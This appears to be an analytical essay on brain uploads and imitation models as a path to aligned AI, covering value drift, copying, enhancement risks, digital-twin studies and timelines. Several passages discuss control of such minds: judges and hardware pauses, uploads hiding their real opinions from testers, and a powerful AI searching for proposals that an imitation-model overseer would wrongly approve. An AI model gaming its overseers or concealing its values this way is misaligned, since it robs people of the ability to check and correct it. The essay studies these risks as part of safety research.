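Uploads are best suited to long moral deliberation. Many people wouldn't accept an AI's conclusion about what humanity should value, however clever the AI was, and no living person can think for 200 years. But an upload running at five times human speed would still need 40 years to do that much thinking. Living people could also deliberate for those 40 years if the decision could wait. If it had to be made within a month, the upload would gain only four extra months of thought.

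Uploads would have a clearer advantage if they ran hundreds of times faster, as Salamon imagined. Until they do, their most distinctive use in moral deliberation would be to run one person through the same ten years several times and see which of her conclusions depended on chance.

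## Would an upload's values survive copying, speed and enhancement?

A perfect upload of a decent woman would at first want exactly what she wanted before the scan. The argument from copying works only if she keeps wanting roughly the same things through years of work, across many copies, and after engineers have improved her mind. Salamon calls whole brain emulation "not a stable state", partly because uploads could soon design more powerful AI, and partly because competition could make them lose their values.

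### Long years and unusual power

An upload running at five times human speed lives five years for every year outside. An hour-long phone call with her sister takes five hours of her time, most of it spent waiting. She would soon find other uploads easier to talk to, and she would get her sense of what is normal from them.

A small group that talks mostly to itself can go wrong together. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that a close-knit cohort of biologically enhanced people may make correlated mistakes and check one another less. Operators could easily reduce this risk among uploads by slowing them to human speed for evenings with their families.

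Age might matter too. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by brain emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries. But at five times human speed, two subjective centuries would take 40 calendar years, so early uploads would have to cope with loneliness long before then.

Power is a more immediate danger. Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, though he concedes that people who become autocrats may be a biased sample. If autocrats mostly act on what they already wanted before they had power, a project could avoid the problem by choosing someone else, but a good choice gives much less protection if power changes people. Dearnaley also argues that a would-be dictator wouldn't settle for a virtual palace, because dictators want real people to admire and obey them.

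Human tyrants depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but an upload tyrant might not. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a government that tests one saved upload for loyalty and then staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with copies, possibly one for every other resident. The government would replace each copy with a fresh one before that copy's opinions had time to change. Shulman points out that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on terrible weapons, or could become a permanent tyranny.

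### Copies that diverge

Two copies of the same woman start out identical and then have different experiences. The questionnaire studies described earlier suggest that a year or so of life moves a person's values by about 0.6 standard deviations, excluding the ordinary inconsistency of questionnaire answers. If two copies changed independently, after a year of their own time they would differ by 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 standard deviations. Two strangers typically differ by 1.41, or about 1.2 with the same inconsistency excluded. The 0.85 figure is probably too high, because people with the same temperament should react alike, but a group of copies still couldn't count on agreeing for long.

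Shulman proposes that copies consent to deletion after a limited time, before they diverge. Salamon notes that "Big Brother could do this to keep your goals in a particular arrangement."

Deleting a copy also loses what it has learned, so for longer jobs operators could let an upload study what the job requires, save her new state, and make the next copies from that. Drift could then build up only along the chain of saved states, so testers could concentrate on comparing each new state with the original. Hanson also warns in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind, so a group that kept restarting from a single central copy would lose most of what its members had worked out.

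### Selection for copies that work hardest

The values of a population can change even if no individual upload's values change, because some uploads get copied more than others. In the competitive market Hanson describes, most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. These copies work perhaps 12 hours of every subjective day. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start a task at the beginning of the working day and end or retire when it is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Hanson expects uploads to regard the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

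Even weak selection works quickly. Suppose 1% of uploads don't mind being deleted, and this makes their ratio to the rest grow by 10% with each round of copying. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so they become a majority after about 49 rounds, or about four years of monthly copying.

Shulman thinks the process could end in "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members would all sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. People suited to forming such groups may already exist, since in a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers, ordinary people would be horrified, whereas a superorganism could treat the losses as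 routine deletions and make new copies.

Hanson replies that most of these gains don't require superorganisms. A copy could agree before its creation to the terms on which its life will end, and ordinary contracts and property rights could cover the other terms. That would select only mildly for people who accept such deals. He also observes that cells in a body share aims more closely than members of a family do, and family members more closely than citizens of a nation, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale.

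Hanson is persuasive about superorganisms taking over the world, but mild selection is enough to change what most uploads care about. This selection wouldn't require a market. Early uploads would be few and very expensive, and their operators would decide whom to copy, so an operator with a deadline will tend to copy the upload who complains least.

### Why a gain in ability can change what someone wants

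Nick Bostrom calls the strategy of starting with a well-motivated mind and making it smarter "augmentation", according to *Superintelligence 14*, another part of the reading guide to his book. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview objects that the hard part of alignment is keeping a mind's preferences the same while its intelligence grows, and that this is just as hard for a human mind. The objection seems right, although starting with a person at least means the preferences already exist.

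Engineers could add neurons to an upload, strengthen connections or speed up learning at its synapses. Shulman suggests imitating the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic changes, and expects most such experiments to leave an upload impaired or mentally ill. Speeding up the whole brain evenly is less disruptive because every part still receives the signals it normally would. Most other changes alter the balance between parts.

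Williams syndrome may show how changing the balance between parts of the cortex can affect social behavior. People with the condition, who lack a small piece of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable, and as children they often have little fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has hypothesized that this happens because the back of their cortex is unusually small while the front is spared, so signals from the front have more influence than usual. If he is right, enlarging the front of an upload's cortex to improve her planning could also change how she feels about strangers.

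Faster learning could have a similar side effect. In the model of dopamine learning given earlier, a higher learning rate *α* makes a single experience count for more. Suppose the upload values an old friend's company at 10, and the friend then lets her down badly, for a reward of 0. With *α* = 0.25, the value falls to 7.5 and the friendship survives. If engineers had raised *α* to 0.75 so that she could learn new skills faster, the value would fall to 2.5. Real brains have many learning rates, and engineers might change only some of them, but they would first have to know which ones affect loyalty.

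Byrnes's theory suggests another way enhancement could go wrong. He proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, trigger innate reactions such as guilt. A cortex with a billion extra neurons would produce patterns of activity that these predictors had not been trained on. The upload might then think up a cruel plan and feel nothing, because the plan took a form that her old brain couldn't have produced. The predictors could relearn from new experience, but they would have to do so without the experiences of another childhood.

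Her values could also change without any fault in her brain, because a cleverer person notices more arguments. In the comments on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a reader worries that kindness without a specific commitment to the people now alive could turn into a form of utilitarianism under which their resources would be better used for other beings. The essay's author replies that killing people isn't kind, but that is reassuring only if the enhanced upload still means the same thing by "kind".

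Bostrom has proposed a rough test for hidden drawbacks, which is to ask why a purely beneficial change that could easily have arisen by mutation hasn't already evolved. For example, if raising levels of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine improves memory with no drawbacks, it is odd that brains don't produce more. For uploads, the answer is often that evolution faced limits that don't apply to software. Extra brain tissue required scarce food, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. The test is little help in judging effects on values, though, because a change could have helped our ancestors raise more children and still made them crueller.

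Engineers would also tend to improve what they can measure, and IQ is easier to measure than wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

### Fifty small steps

Small risks to an upload's values add up over many enhancements, even though enhancing her gradually seems safer. Suppose engineers make 50 changes, each with a 1% chance of harming her values. If the risks are independent, the probability that her values survive is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. If testers catch and undo nine in ten of the harmful changes, the risk per change falls to 0.1% and the probability rises to 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

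These figures are invented, and the second depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the risk stays at 1%, although later changes are probably more dangerous because each change takes the brain further from anything evolution has tested. The other is that the checks keep working equally well as the upload becomes cleverer than the people or copies who examine her. The table relaxes these assumptions.

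| Risk of harm at each step | Share of harmful changes caught | Probability that values survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | None | 0.61 |
| 1% throughout | 90% throughout | 0.95 |
| Rising evenly from 1% to 5.9% | 90% throughout | 0.84 |
| 1% throughout | Falling evenly from 90% to none | 0.76 |
| Rising evenly from 1% to 5.9% | Falling evenly from 90% to none | 0.31 |

Dependence between steps can sometimes improve the odds. If the engineers' method is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 2% risk each time, the average risk at each step is still 1%, but without any checks her values survive with probability 0.68 instead of 0.61. A project could also stop early. Most of the danger in the table's last row comes in the later steps, so ten changes would be much safer than 50.

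Testing also takes time. If testers watched an upload for six months of its own time after each change, 50 changes would take 25 years of its time, or five calendar years at five times human speed. A rival who skipped the tests would finish far sooner, and Shulman expects fierce competition to force uploads to adopt changes that risk insanity or altered values.

### Who should judge the changes?

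An enhanced upload is a poor judge of her own enhancement. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains why with a story about Gandhi, who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might sensibly decide to stop after five pills, but by then he is already 5% less opposed to murder, and he would also accept being a little worse. If every version of Gandhi tolerates a slightly more violent successor, he ends up a murderer without ever making a choice that seemed unreasonable to him.

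Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit in advance and make it hard to break, for instance by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The equivalent for an upload is to compare each new version with the original instead of the previous one. An unmodified copy could be the judge, with the power to undo any change. The operators would need to restore the judge from its saved state before each comparison, or its values would drift too.

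*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful about self-judgement. The essay is about people who enhance themselves through brain implants, but its argument also applies to uploads. It argues that people can see and steer some of their own mental processes, and that they would get better at this as they became more intelligent and learned more neuroscience. Many of the ways a mind can go wrong are also disabling, so a person affected by them is unlikely to take over the world. The essay mentions a patient who kept stimulating herself through an electrode in her brain and neglected all her obligations. It acknowledges that some changes, such as caring less about outsiders, would leave a person fully capable, and it has no method for dealing with failures that nobody predicts.

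An upload could do better than the essay's cyborgs, because she could inspect every neuron and try a change on a copy first. But introspection gives a person control over her values, and she could use that control to get rid of guilt she found inconvenient. She would also be examining herself with the same brain that the engineers are changing.

An unmodified judge has the opposite weakness. It may reject real moral progress because it can't follow the reasoning, or approve a bad change because the enhanced upload argues so well. A commenter on the essay proposes narrowing the gap with a chain of judges, in which an older version advises an intermediate one that can still reverse changes. The commenter also recommends replacing small parts one at a time, having versions vote, and having the upload try to stay honest with its evaluators. The commenter argues that no fixed procedure would be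 enough, so the upload must keep thinking about how to improve safely.

The judges should be uploads of several different people, not copies of one. People outside the computer should also keep control of the hardware, so they can pause everything if the judges disagree or start to agree suspiciously often. Living people could still follow events if the uploads ran at five times human speed, but at a thousand times, the uploads would have more than five years to act over a weekend before anyone noticed.

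### Choosing the person

These safeguards protect the values an upload starts with, so they are harmful if those values are bad. An upload of a tyrant, for example, would be worse if its values were perfectly stable than if they drifted. Dearnaley cites the invention of locks and police as evidence that people are not reliably aligned with one another.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing people with long careers spent helping others, good introspection, and close friends and relatives who speak well of them in interviews. The commenter who proposed the chain of judges adds a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice, with no expectation of reward. This criterion seems especially good because an upload with great power would have to keep its promises to people who could no longer enforce them.

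Other pressures would favor different people. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, since they would be the most productive. The scan also destroys the brain, so every candidate must be willing to die or believe that an upload counts as survival, and people like that may be unusual in other ways.

No selection process is perfect, which is a strong reason to upload more than one person. Suppose 30% of otherwise suitable candidates would misuse great power, and screening removes 90% of them while passing everyone else. About 4% of those who passed would still misuse it. A project with a single upload would then have a 4% chance of giving all its power to someone who would misuse it. With ten uploads, the chance that at least one would misuse power rises to about 34%, but the chance that most of them would is only about one in a million.

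That calculation assumes the screening mistakes are independent and the ten keep roughly equal power. If one upload could copy herself freely or enhance herself faster than the others, a single screening mistake would be enough. Dearnaley therefore proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote, and that any upload who uses abilities such as copying or self-enhancement accept controls in return, such as loss of mental privacy or close supervision. Both rules seem sensible for a small early group if people outside it can enforce them.

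### What people would owe an upload

Many of these safeguards would be serious wrongs if anyone used them on a living person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't an upload of any one person. When she makes a bad choice, engineers erase the memory and adjust her brain. They test her by tricking her into thinking she has escaped. For office work, they restart her in a state where she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday.

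Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. An accurate upload of one person would avoid some of these wrongs because it could think coherently from the start, whereas Emma needs millions of subjective years of trial and error to do so. But rolling back an enhancement would still erase someone's memories, and limiting an upload's abilities would still stunt her.

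The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall. Bradley and Saad, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, answer that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. Pleasure given to one copy also doesn't compensate another copy that the company deleted. The company can't easily plead self-defence either, because it knowingly created the danger.

Consent would make a large difference. An upload has an advantage over Emma because the original person can agree to the conditions before the scan, as long as the upload can later withdraw. How the agreement came about also matters. A woman who has always thought that losing an hour-old copy is no worse than forgetting an hour can reasonably agree to work as a spur, but agreement is worth very little from someone whose brain engineers adjusted until she thought so.

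Pausing an upload is the mildest form of control if someone restarts her, though her friends may have aged or died in the meantime. A reset does more harm the more it erases. Resetting her after an hour is like making her forget a dull meeting, but resetting her after ten years of moral deliberation erases a decade of friendships and changed opinions. Before resetting a long-lived copy, operators should at least save her current state. At the storage price used earlier for scan images, keeping an upload's 5.4 petabytes would cost about $1 million a year, the same as running her for 27 hours.

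A reader of *3. Uploading* accepts that controlling and experimenting on an uploaded person would be dystopian, but would do it if humanity's survival depended on it. That might be defensible in a real emergency, but it would also be dangerous, because an upload with human values would resent slavery as any human would. Bradley and Saad compare such an upload to a prisoner, who has good reason to follow the prison's rules without sharing its aims. An upload who expected to be deleted for failing a test would have the same reason to hide her real opinions, so testers would learn less from each test.

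Deceiving her has a similar drawback. If she can never tell whether a situation is real, she may behave well everywhere in case someone is watching, as Hanson expects ems to do. But she would also have no reason to believe her operators when they promised to treat her fairly. An upload who is paid, can refuse a task, and has seen her operators keep their word has much less to gain by hiding that something in her has changed.

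## Could a model trained on a person's words and actions do instead?

Uploading a person would destroy their brain, and the upload might cost $40,000 an hour to run. A much cheaper proposal is to skip the scan and train a model to imitate the person, using their writing, speech and choices, and perhaps recordings of their brain. Such a model might need only a few chips. The person would also stay alive, so anyone who doubted one of the model's answers could ask them.

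People are already trying simple versions of this. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one reader describes "sideloading", giving a language model a very long prompt about someone and having it act as that person. Another thinks existing language models could emulate someone to some degree if they had a large number of her conversations on many topics, along with documents such as a diary and photo albums. Wyeth also wants to imitate people, but he expects prompting or fine-tuning a language model to fail in unfamiliar situations, and his own plan is much more demanding.

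### Wyeth's plan for uploading without a scanner

Wyeth thinks it is very hard to build an AI that is smarter than a person and aligned with her unless it has an emulation of her at its core. The AI would have to predict what she wanted across many kinds of tasks in order to serve her. He expects its model of her to grow into a full emulation, so aligning the AI would amount to gradually uploading her by watching her.

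The obvious first step is to record what a person does in many situations and train a network to predict it. Ideally, the network would learn to reproduce the processes in her brain, so it would also correctly predict what she would do in new situations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that predicting a person can be harder than being that person, just as an alien actress who plays a human convincingly must be cleverer than the human. Suppose a woman approves a certain kind of request 70% of the time. An emulation of her makes one choice per run, but estimating the 70% from its choices with a typical error of one percentage point would take about 2,100 runs. Training rewards a network for getting such probabilities right, so its task is harder than her brain's. The network might therefore develop a reasoner that is smarter than she is and only imitates her.

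Wyeth accepts this argument but sees a way around it. If the network had enough information to determine her choice, predicting the choice would be no harder than emulating her. His plan has roughly five steps:

1. Record her brain and body, as well as her actions, in many situations.
2. Train a new network to predict her actions from the recordings. It should not start from an existing language model, so that it probably won't be much smarter than she is if the other precautions fail.
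3. Gradually make the brain recordings older. A network that sees her brain as she acts can read off a choice she has already made, but one that sees only an earlier recording must work out how she gets to the choice.
4. Develop a theory of how the network can go on learning safely, since people learn too.
5. Give the finished emulation more computing power, so that it can do more thinking than she can.

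Wyeth later added that the "biggest obstacle" is making sure the network doesn't need to predict the world outside her. Suppose her phone rings while she is working. If the recordings leave out the sound, the network can predict when she will reach for the phone only by modelling who calls her and why. Training would then reward it for modelling her colleagues, the news and eventually much else, and it could become a general predictor of the world instead of a copy of her. To prevent this, the recordings must include everything outside her that affects what she does. Wyeth says this would require a very carefully constructed environment, and he isn't sure how hard that would be.

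A controlled room would help, but a woman who spent a year in one would probably never face a betrayal or a war there, so the network would have no examples of how she responds to them.

The plan also needs far more data than anyone can collect. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best electrodes record several thousand neurons at once. Even 5,000 would be only one neuron in 17 million, probably too few to determine a person's choices, so Yudkowsky's objection would still apply. There is also too little text. One volunteer's private messages over ten years came to about 1.2 million tokens, whereas large language models train on trillions. A network trained from scratch on those messages would have about a millionth of the usual text.

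### Objections from Wyeth's readers

One commenter doubts that the network would act like the person in unfamiliar situations, which machine learning notoriously handles badly. Wyeth replies that networks are rapidly getting better at handling them and that theorists understand the problem better than they did. If the problem proves too hard, he thinks designers could make the network's abilities fail along with its values, so that it would be incompetent rather than dangerous, but he only sketches how. In people, at least, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can change values while leaving intelligence intact.

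The same commenter asks why the AI needs to contain a person, since there may be facts about how to turn someone's muddled feelings into consistent preferences, and an AI could apply them. Wyeth suspects that a person's values are about as complex as her mind, so finding out what she values more or less requires running her mind. The commenter objects to basing a safety plan on a disputed position in moral philosophy. Wyeth answers that if such facts exist, some emulations could discover them later, once the immediate danger from AI had passed. This is a reasonable answer if the first emulations are good at philosophy and nobody gives them irreversible power before they finish that work.

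Other readers worry that a company that used only copies of people might lose to a competitor that built minds with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. Wyeth hopes that regulation would stop the second company or that emulations would learn to improve themselves safely. He concedes that pure imitation would probably need far more computing power than ordinary AI to reach the same ability, so he would like governments to pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research.

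One reader suggests instead letting an AI learn about the whole world, including the person, and then extracting its model of her. Phone calls would no longer be a problem, because the AI could model the callers too. It could also update its model of her as she changed. But someone would have to find that model inside a huge network and separate it from everything else the network has learned, and Wyeth thinks this would be harder than imitation.

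### What a diary leaves out

The language model in Zanichelli and colleagues' diary example would probably invent memories, because a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain.

At two bytes per token, the volunteer's ten years of messages would fill about 2.3 megabytes. The finished map of a human brain would take up about two petabytes, nearly a billion times as much.

This comparison somewhat understates the diary's usefulness, since much of the map may have little to do with what a person values. A language model has also already learned a great deal about people in general, so the diary only has to supply what is unusual about its writer. For example, if she writes lovingly about her dog, the model can safely predict that she wouldn't kick a stranger's dog.

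A model trained on a person's words and actions could get her motives wrong, because very different people could leave the same record. Suppose two women have always treated their employees well, one because she cares about them and the other because she fears for her reputation. Their records might be almost identical until someone gave each of them power that nobody could take away. A model trained on either woman's records would have to infer her motive, probably from what similar people usually do, whereas a good emulation would contain the motive itself. A wrong inference would matter little for predicting how she would answer an email, but a great deal for deciding whether to put a copy of her in charge of something.

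### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a language model that tries to answer as one particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies that seemed very encouraging. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews, and Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to more than 500 questions each. The twins matched people's answers roughly 85 to 88% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked the same questions again.

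Those scores turned out to be misleading. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Toubia's participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 took part. The researchers gave the twins the same questions and varied how much information about the person each twin received. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale.

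| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Age, income, politics and other demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy. They helped the twins distinguish between people, which the correlation measures, but only slightly. Even after correcting the twins' average and spread, a correlation of 0.20 gives a typical gap of about 1.26 standard deviations between the two sets of scores, by the earlier formula. The gap between two strangers would be 1.41.

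Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how the early scores could be so high. Many questions have a typical answer, so a model can do well by giving that answer for everybody. In their reconstruction of Toubia's test, the other participants' average answer reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The average also beat the twins in the three other datasets they examined.

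To find out what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answer was from the average. If a woman rates a policy 80 out of 100 and the average is 60, her deviation is 20. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the twin recovered about 10%.

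Fine-tuning on people's answers made the twins worse at this in both datasets where the researchers could check. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Today's best models are stronger than any of these and may do better.

The records contain more information than the twins extracted. A simple statistical model that used the same records, and also learned from other people's answers to each question, explained about 15% of the variation in deviations, compared with 5% for the twins. That is still only a quarter of the stable part, and some of the rest may not be in the records.

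### Errors that lean the same way

Many of an imitation model's errors are systematic, which makes them harder to tolerate than random ones. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm that one causes as worse than harm that one allows. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but digital twins running on five different language models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. The twins on all five models erred in the same direction, showing much less of this reluctance than people do.

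Peng and colleagues found other errors that their twins shared. The twins' answers were better informed and more rational than those of the people they represented, and showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. The twins were also less accurate when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, so they may be poor at predicting what someone would do when nobody was watching.

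A panel of imitation models of fifty different people would be much less varied than it looked if all fifty ran on the same language model. When a person's records didn't cover a question, their imitation would probably give the language model's default answer.

### Sounding like someone and judging like her

Imitation models are better at copying how people talk. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built several models of a volunteer from ten years of messages, then asked seven acquaintances and five strangers to rank real and generated replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The strangers ranked one model's replies above the real ones, but the acquaintances ranked the real ones highest. Fine-tuning helped most with style, while looking up old messages helped most with opinions.

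A machine did better in a later test. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system at the same time, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. That isn't reliably better than guessing, but with so few rounds, the true rate of correct picks could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The test also gave players a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to discourage questions about shared memories. It provides little evidence about whether the system shares the author's values.

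Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested conversation and judgement separately. They made twins of 710 people from recorded video calls, then had the twins meet in 355 pairs. The people in each pair had also met and rated how much they liked each other. A language model's ratings based on the twins' conversations had a correlation of 0.28 with the real ratings, almost as good as the 0.32 it achieved by reading the real conversations.

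The twins were much worse at judging for their owners. They correctly picked which person in a pair liked the other more only 53 to 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. They gave partners an average rating of about 4.4 out of 7, while people gave 6.0. In an exploratory second round, training the twins to talk more like their owners reduced the correlation from 0.28 to 0.13, partly because they started repeating whole sentences.

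If a digital twin can't reliably predict whether a person will like a stranger, which is a fairly simple judgement, it would be reckless to assume that it could predict whether that person would start a war.

### Would brain recordings help?

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) argues that models should be trained on brain recordings, because a person's actions reveal only a small part of what happens in the brain. For example, a recording might show that someone hesitated before giving a confident answer. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment.

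Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analyse how many ordinary training examples a recording can replace. Let *ε*(*n*B, *n*T) be a model's error after training on *n*B brain recordings and *n*T ordinary examples. They define the exchange rate *ρ* by

*ε*(*n*B, *n*T) = *ε*(0, *n*T + *ρn*B).

If each recording is worth a tenth of an ordinary example (*ρ* = 0.1), a thousand recordings are worth a hundred examples. In a simplified model, recordings save a smaller share of examples as ordinary examples become plentiful. This is encouraging for imitating one person, because examples of their hardest moral choices are rare. Recordings can make a model more reliable in some new situations by showing which features the brain ignores, but they can make it worse in others.

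Experiments so far have shown modest gains, mostly on tasks that have little to do with values. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training speech models on several people's brain responses made the models up to 50% better at matching such responses, including those of new people. That suggests the models learned what listeners have in common. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) took existing scalp recordings of electrical activity from 30 people as they read, and learned to predict each person's signals from a language model's internal activity. However, the patterns that worked for one person didn't transfer to others.

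None of these studies tested whether brain recordings help a model predict one person's moral choices. Researchers could test this now by recording volunteers in a brain scanner while they make some choices, then comparing how well models trained with and without the recordings predict their other choices. The experiment would cost much less than scanning even a mouse brain.

### Jobs for an imitation model

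An imitation model could be useful where the person has already answered similar questions and can still correct it. For instance, it could sort a thousand routine requests into those she would probably approve and those she should read herself. Even this requires care, because *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine leading language models predicted 1,000 people's decisions about sharing their data, and the best was right only 40.4% of the time.

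Wyeth suggests that an emulation of a person could help her even if it ran for only twenty seconds, by warning her that she would soon regret a step in her reasoning. A good imitation model might be able to give her the same kind of warning about everyday mistakes.

Imitation models would also be useful for testing uploads. Engineers could train one on all of a woman's records from before her scan, then ask it and the upload the same questions. If the upload answered no better than the model, its answers would be weak evidence that it had kept anything from her brain. The comparison might also reveal that engineers had added a language model to make a poor emulation sound like her.

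Overseeing a powerful AI is much harder. The AI could search for proposals that the imitation model would approve and the person would reject, and the twin studies suggest that there would be many. An accurate emulation would be safer than the imitation model, but so would the living person, who would cost far less.

Long moral deliberation is the task that most clearly needs an emulation. A model trained to imitate a person could produce ten years of plausible reflections, but its conclusions would depend heavily on the underlying language model and on how its designers let it learn. The person's records can't show how arguments she has never heard would change her mind, so the model would need something like her brain's own rules for learning.

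## Could uploads arrive in time to matter, and is the research safe to pursue?

Long moral deliberation seems to need an upload rather than an imitation model, but uploads may come too late for the decisions that matter most. *We have to Upgrade* (2023) describes a race between enhancing human minds and losing control of AI. Its author roughly guessed that enhancement would take 15 years and that people had six years left in control. The 15-year guess was mainly for brain implants, and the author thought uploading was further off.

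### Forecasts about twenty years apart

In an essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons gives optimistic dates for brain emulation. He thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until the late 2090s.

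Even these dates are for something less than an upload. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't have any one person's memories or personality. In an older forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible futures for computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

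Forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its main evidence is a November report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping.

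According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nobody had something close to one by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. This disagreement hardly matters for uploading, because a difference of a year or two is small next to a gap of about twenty years.

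### Building an upload with advanced AI

The gap might shrink, because AI that can replace researchers could also work on uploading. Schons doubts that this would greatly change his dates. He expects AI to speed up some tasks enormously, but uploading has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve biological tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* instead thinks advanced AI could develop brain emulation quickly.

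In the 2026 memo, djbinder assumes that AI does all the thinking and asks how long the physical work would still take. Three steps have to happen mostly in order.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them |
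| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each attempt takes weeks, and at least one is likely to fail |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, however many machines there are |

Together these steps take 7 to 20 months. Djbinder's most optimistic total is about six months, which would require that some steps overlap, good simulations replace most experiments, the first attempt succeeds and about $10 billion of equipment is available. Djbinder thinks it would more realistically take over a year.

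Researchers might learn part of the rules before advanced AI arrives, which would shorten the longest step. A completely new way of scanning would save even more time, but djbinder doubts that even a superintelligence would find one.

Delays seem more likely. Finishing the human scan in three months would take about 64,000 of the fast microscopes that djbinder hopes for, but manufacturers now make only a few hundred roughly similar research microscopes a year. Djbinder assumes factories would build them during the laboratory work, but nobody would know how many to build until the mouse trial had shown which proteins the scan must record. If the scan needed eight rounds of imaging, it would take about half a million microscopes.

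The schedule also leaves out time to test the upload. A ten-year trial of its values, run at five times human speed, would add two years and bring the total to about two and a half to four years. A project that skipped the tests could finish sooner, but people would have little reason to trust the upload with anything important.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

Unless AI development slowed, the AI that helped build the first uploads would probably be far more capable than the uploads by the time they were ready. People would already have made the decisions that uploads were meant to help with, or lost the chance to make them.

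Several people who expect fast AI progress want to slow it. Lifland and colleagues call for developers to pause frontier AI or substantially "pace" it, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano once proposed defining an AI's goal through an emulated person's reflection. According to Mowshowitz, he now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

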